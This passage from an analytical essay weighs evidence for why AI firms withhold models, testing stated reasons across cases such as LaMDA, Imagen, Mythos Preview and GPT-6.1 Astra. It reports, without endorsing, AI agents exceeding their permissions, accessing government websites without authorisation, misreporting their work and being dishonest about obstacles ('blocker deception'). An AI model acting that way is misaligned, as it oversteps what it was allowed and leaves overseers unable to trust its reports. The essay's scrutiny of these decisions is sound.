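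3. System cards are better evidence of what a model did than of why executives acted. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes the text. Outside tests reduce this bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research alongside the company's own. But developers usually publish a card when they release a model, so there may be none for a model they cancel. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is an exception.

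4. Named former staff put their own reputations at risk, and others can check what they were in a position to know. They may also hold a grudge, work for a competitor or, like Gaurav Nemade on Google's chatbot, have left too early to know about later decisions.

5. Unnamed staff can describe decisions that are still secret, including ones their employer would rather hide. Readers can't judge how much these people saw or what they want, and alarmed employees are probably overrepresented.

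6. Executives' later recollections come last. Executives know more than anyone else about the decision, but by then they also know how it turned out and want it to look sensible. Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin, for instance, disagree about whether Google was right to hold back its chatbot.

The order of reliability can vary. An account deserves more trust if it harms the person giving it, as when Microsoft's spokesman corrected his own denial about the Bing tests in India. Several unnamed people with different jobs can also be more convincing than one named former employee who has a grievance.

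### Refusals that leave no trace

Even a perfect ranking can't account for decisions that nobody outside the company hears about. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed got their best results when a product was still an idea, because the team could change direction without missing a deadline. Several gave examples where the right solution was not to use AI for a feature. If a team accepts such advice early, there is no finished model to withhold and no engineer upset enough about the decision to tell the press.

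Late refusals to release a model are easier to see than early ones, but they become public selectively. A company may announce one because it expects credit for being careful, and an employee may leak one because they think it was wrong. Announcements therefore probably make companies look more principled than they are, and leaks probably make them look less principled than they are. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

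Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the interviews may underrepresent the most secretive companies.

Companies themselves also find it hard to recognise a successful refusal. Hadley and colleagues heard that responsible AI teams were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they succeed by preventing failures that nobody then sees. One health-sector board counted its approvals and the problems it caught before deployment. Similar figures from large AI developers, including how many models they refused and why, would show much more about their reviews than a few well-known cases can.

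### Four tests of a stated ground

When direct evidence is this patchy, it helps to compare the reason a firm gives with what it does. Four questions are useful.

- **Did the restriction end when the firm fixed the named problem, or when a rival released a similar product?** A firm that means what it says should wait for a fix. However, a rival's release can also reduce the harm that one more model adds, so following a rival isn't always hypocritical.
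- **Did the restriction also cover uses that threatened no revenue?** A firm that only wants to protect an old product has little reason to refuse access to a few outside researchers.
- **Do documents from the time match later statements?** A new reason that appears only after the decision deserves suspicion, especially if it is more flattering.
- **Did the firm bear a cost?** Talking about safety is cheap, but giving up a planned product isn't. The cost has to be one that the firm could foresee, because an expensive mistake doesn't show good intentions.

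| Case and stated ground | Ended by a fix or a rival? | Covered uses that threatened no revenue? | Documents match? | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA: safety and fairness | Rival, after some improvement | Yes, reportedly research access too | Partly; executives later added reputation | Large, but probably not foreseen |
| Imagen: misuse, bias and harmful training data | Rivals first; bias not shown to be fixed | Yes | Partly; an outside audit supports the data problem | Little that outsiders can see |
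| Text watermark: easy to remove, could stigmatise some writers | Neither by August 2024 | No; OpenAI marked images and audio | Partly; its survey also pointed to lost users | None known; releasing it looked more expensive |
| Mythos Preview: hacking ability | Fix, by Anthropic's account | Yes, nearly all ordinary work | Yes, but all from Anthropic | About two months without public sales |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: exceeding permissions and misreporting its work | Neither; a partly improved successor replaced it | Yes, the whole model | Yes, but without scores | A trained model and a planned launch |

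OpenAI's decision to withhold its text watermark does worst on these tests. The company marked pictures and voices but not text, the one area where its survey showed that marking might lose it users. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the worry about people who write in a second language doesn't apply to pictures. But that worry can't explain why OpenAI left out the survey when it gave its reasons publicly.

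The evidence about Google's motives for holding back LaMDA is mixed. Google reportedly refused to let even researchers use the chatbot. This counts against a purely commercial motive, because giving a few researchers access would hardly have threatened its search advertising. The timing of Bard's launch counts against a purely safety-based motive. Google eventually lost two leading engineers and its early lead in chatbots because of the delay, but these losses are little evidence of its motives, since nobody has shown that executives expected to lose so much.

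Google's motives for withholding Imagen are hard to judge because it seems to have given up very little by doing so. Imagen was a research model, and no product team was waiting for it. From outside, a sincere concern about bias would have looked much the same as an excuse for not building a product.

Mythos Preview passes all four tests, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The model's April system card agrees with what Dario Amodei wrote in October, and the company added safeguards before it sold a model of the same class to the public. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but not whether the safeguards or something else, such as a shortage of chips, determined the release date.

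Another OpenAI decision gives some support to its stated reason for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Saachi Jain then explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The same concern therefore led OpenAI to make two costly decisions within days, which makes it less likely that the company invented the reason.

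News outlets disagreed about how much OpenAI was giving up. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, Gangwar called it a cancellation, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. A delay would have meant giving up much less. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so "cancellation" now looks more accurate.

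Being seen to hold back a model could also have helped OpenAI in Washington. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump there, at a time when technology companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models. But it was badly timed for OpenAI's own developer conference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports results on "blocker deception", which concerns whether a model is honest about obstacles to its work. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results on a weakness so close to the one that stopped GPT-6.1, although the cancelled model's scores are still missing.

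All four tests detect a business conflict better than they separate safety from brand risk, because a company that fears embarrassment may also refuse researchers, write consistent memos and give up sales. A more useful clue to brand risk is whether the company allowed uses that the public wouldn't see. Google's internal uses of LaMDA fit a fear of embarrassment well, but they also fit a concern for users' safety, because trained staff are less likely than the public to act on a chatbot's bad advice.
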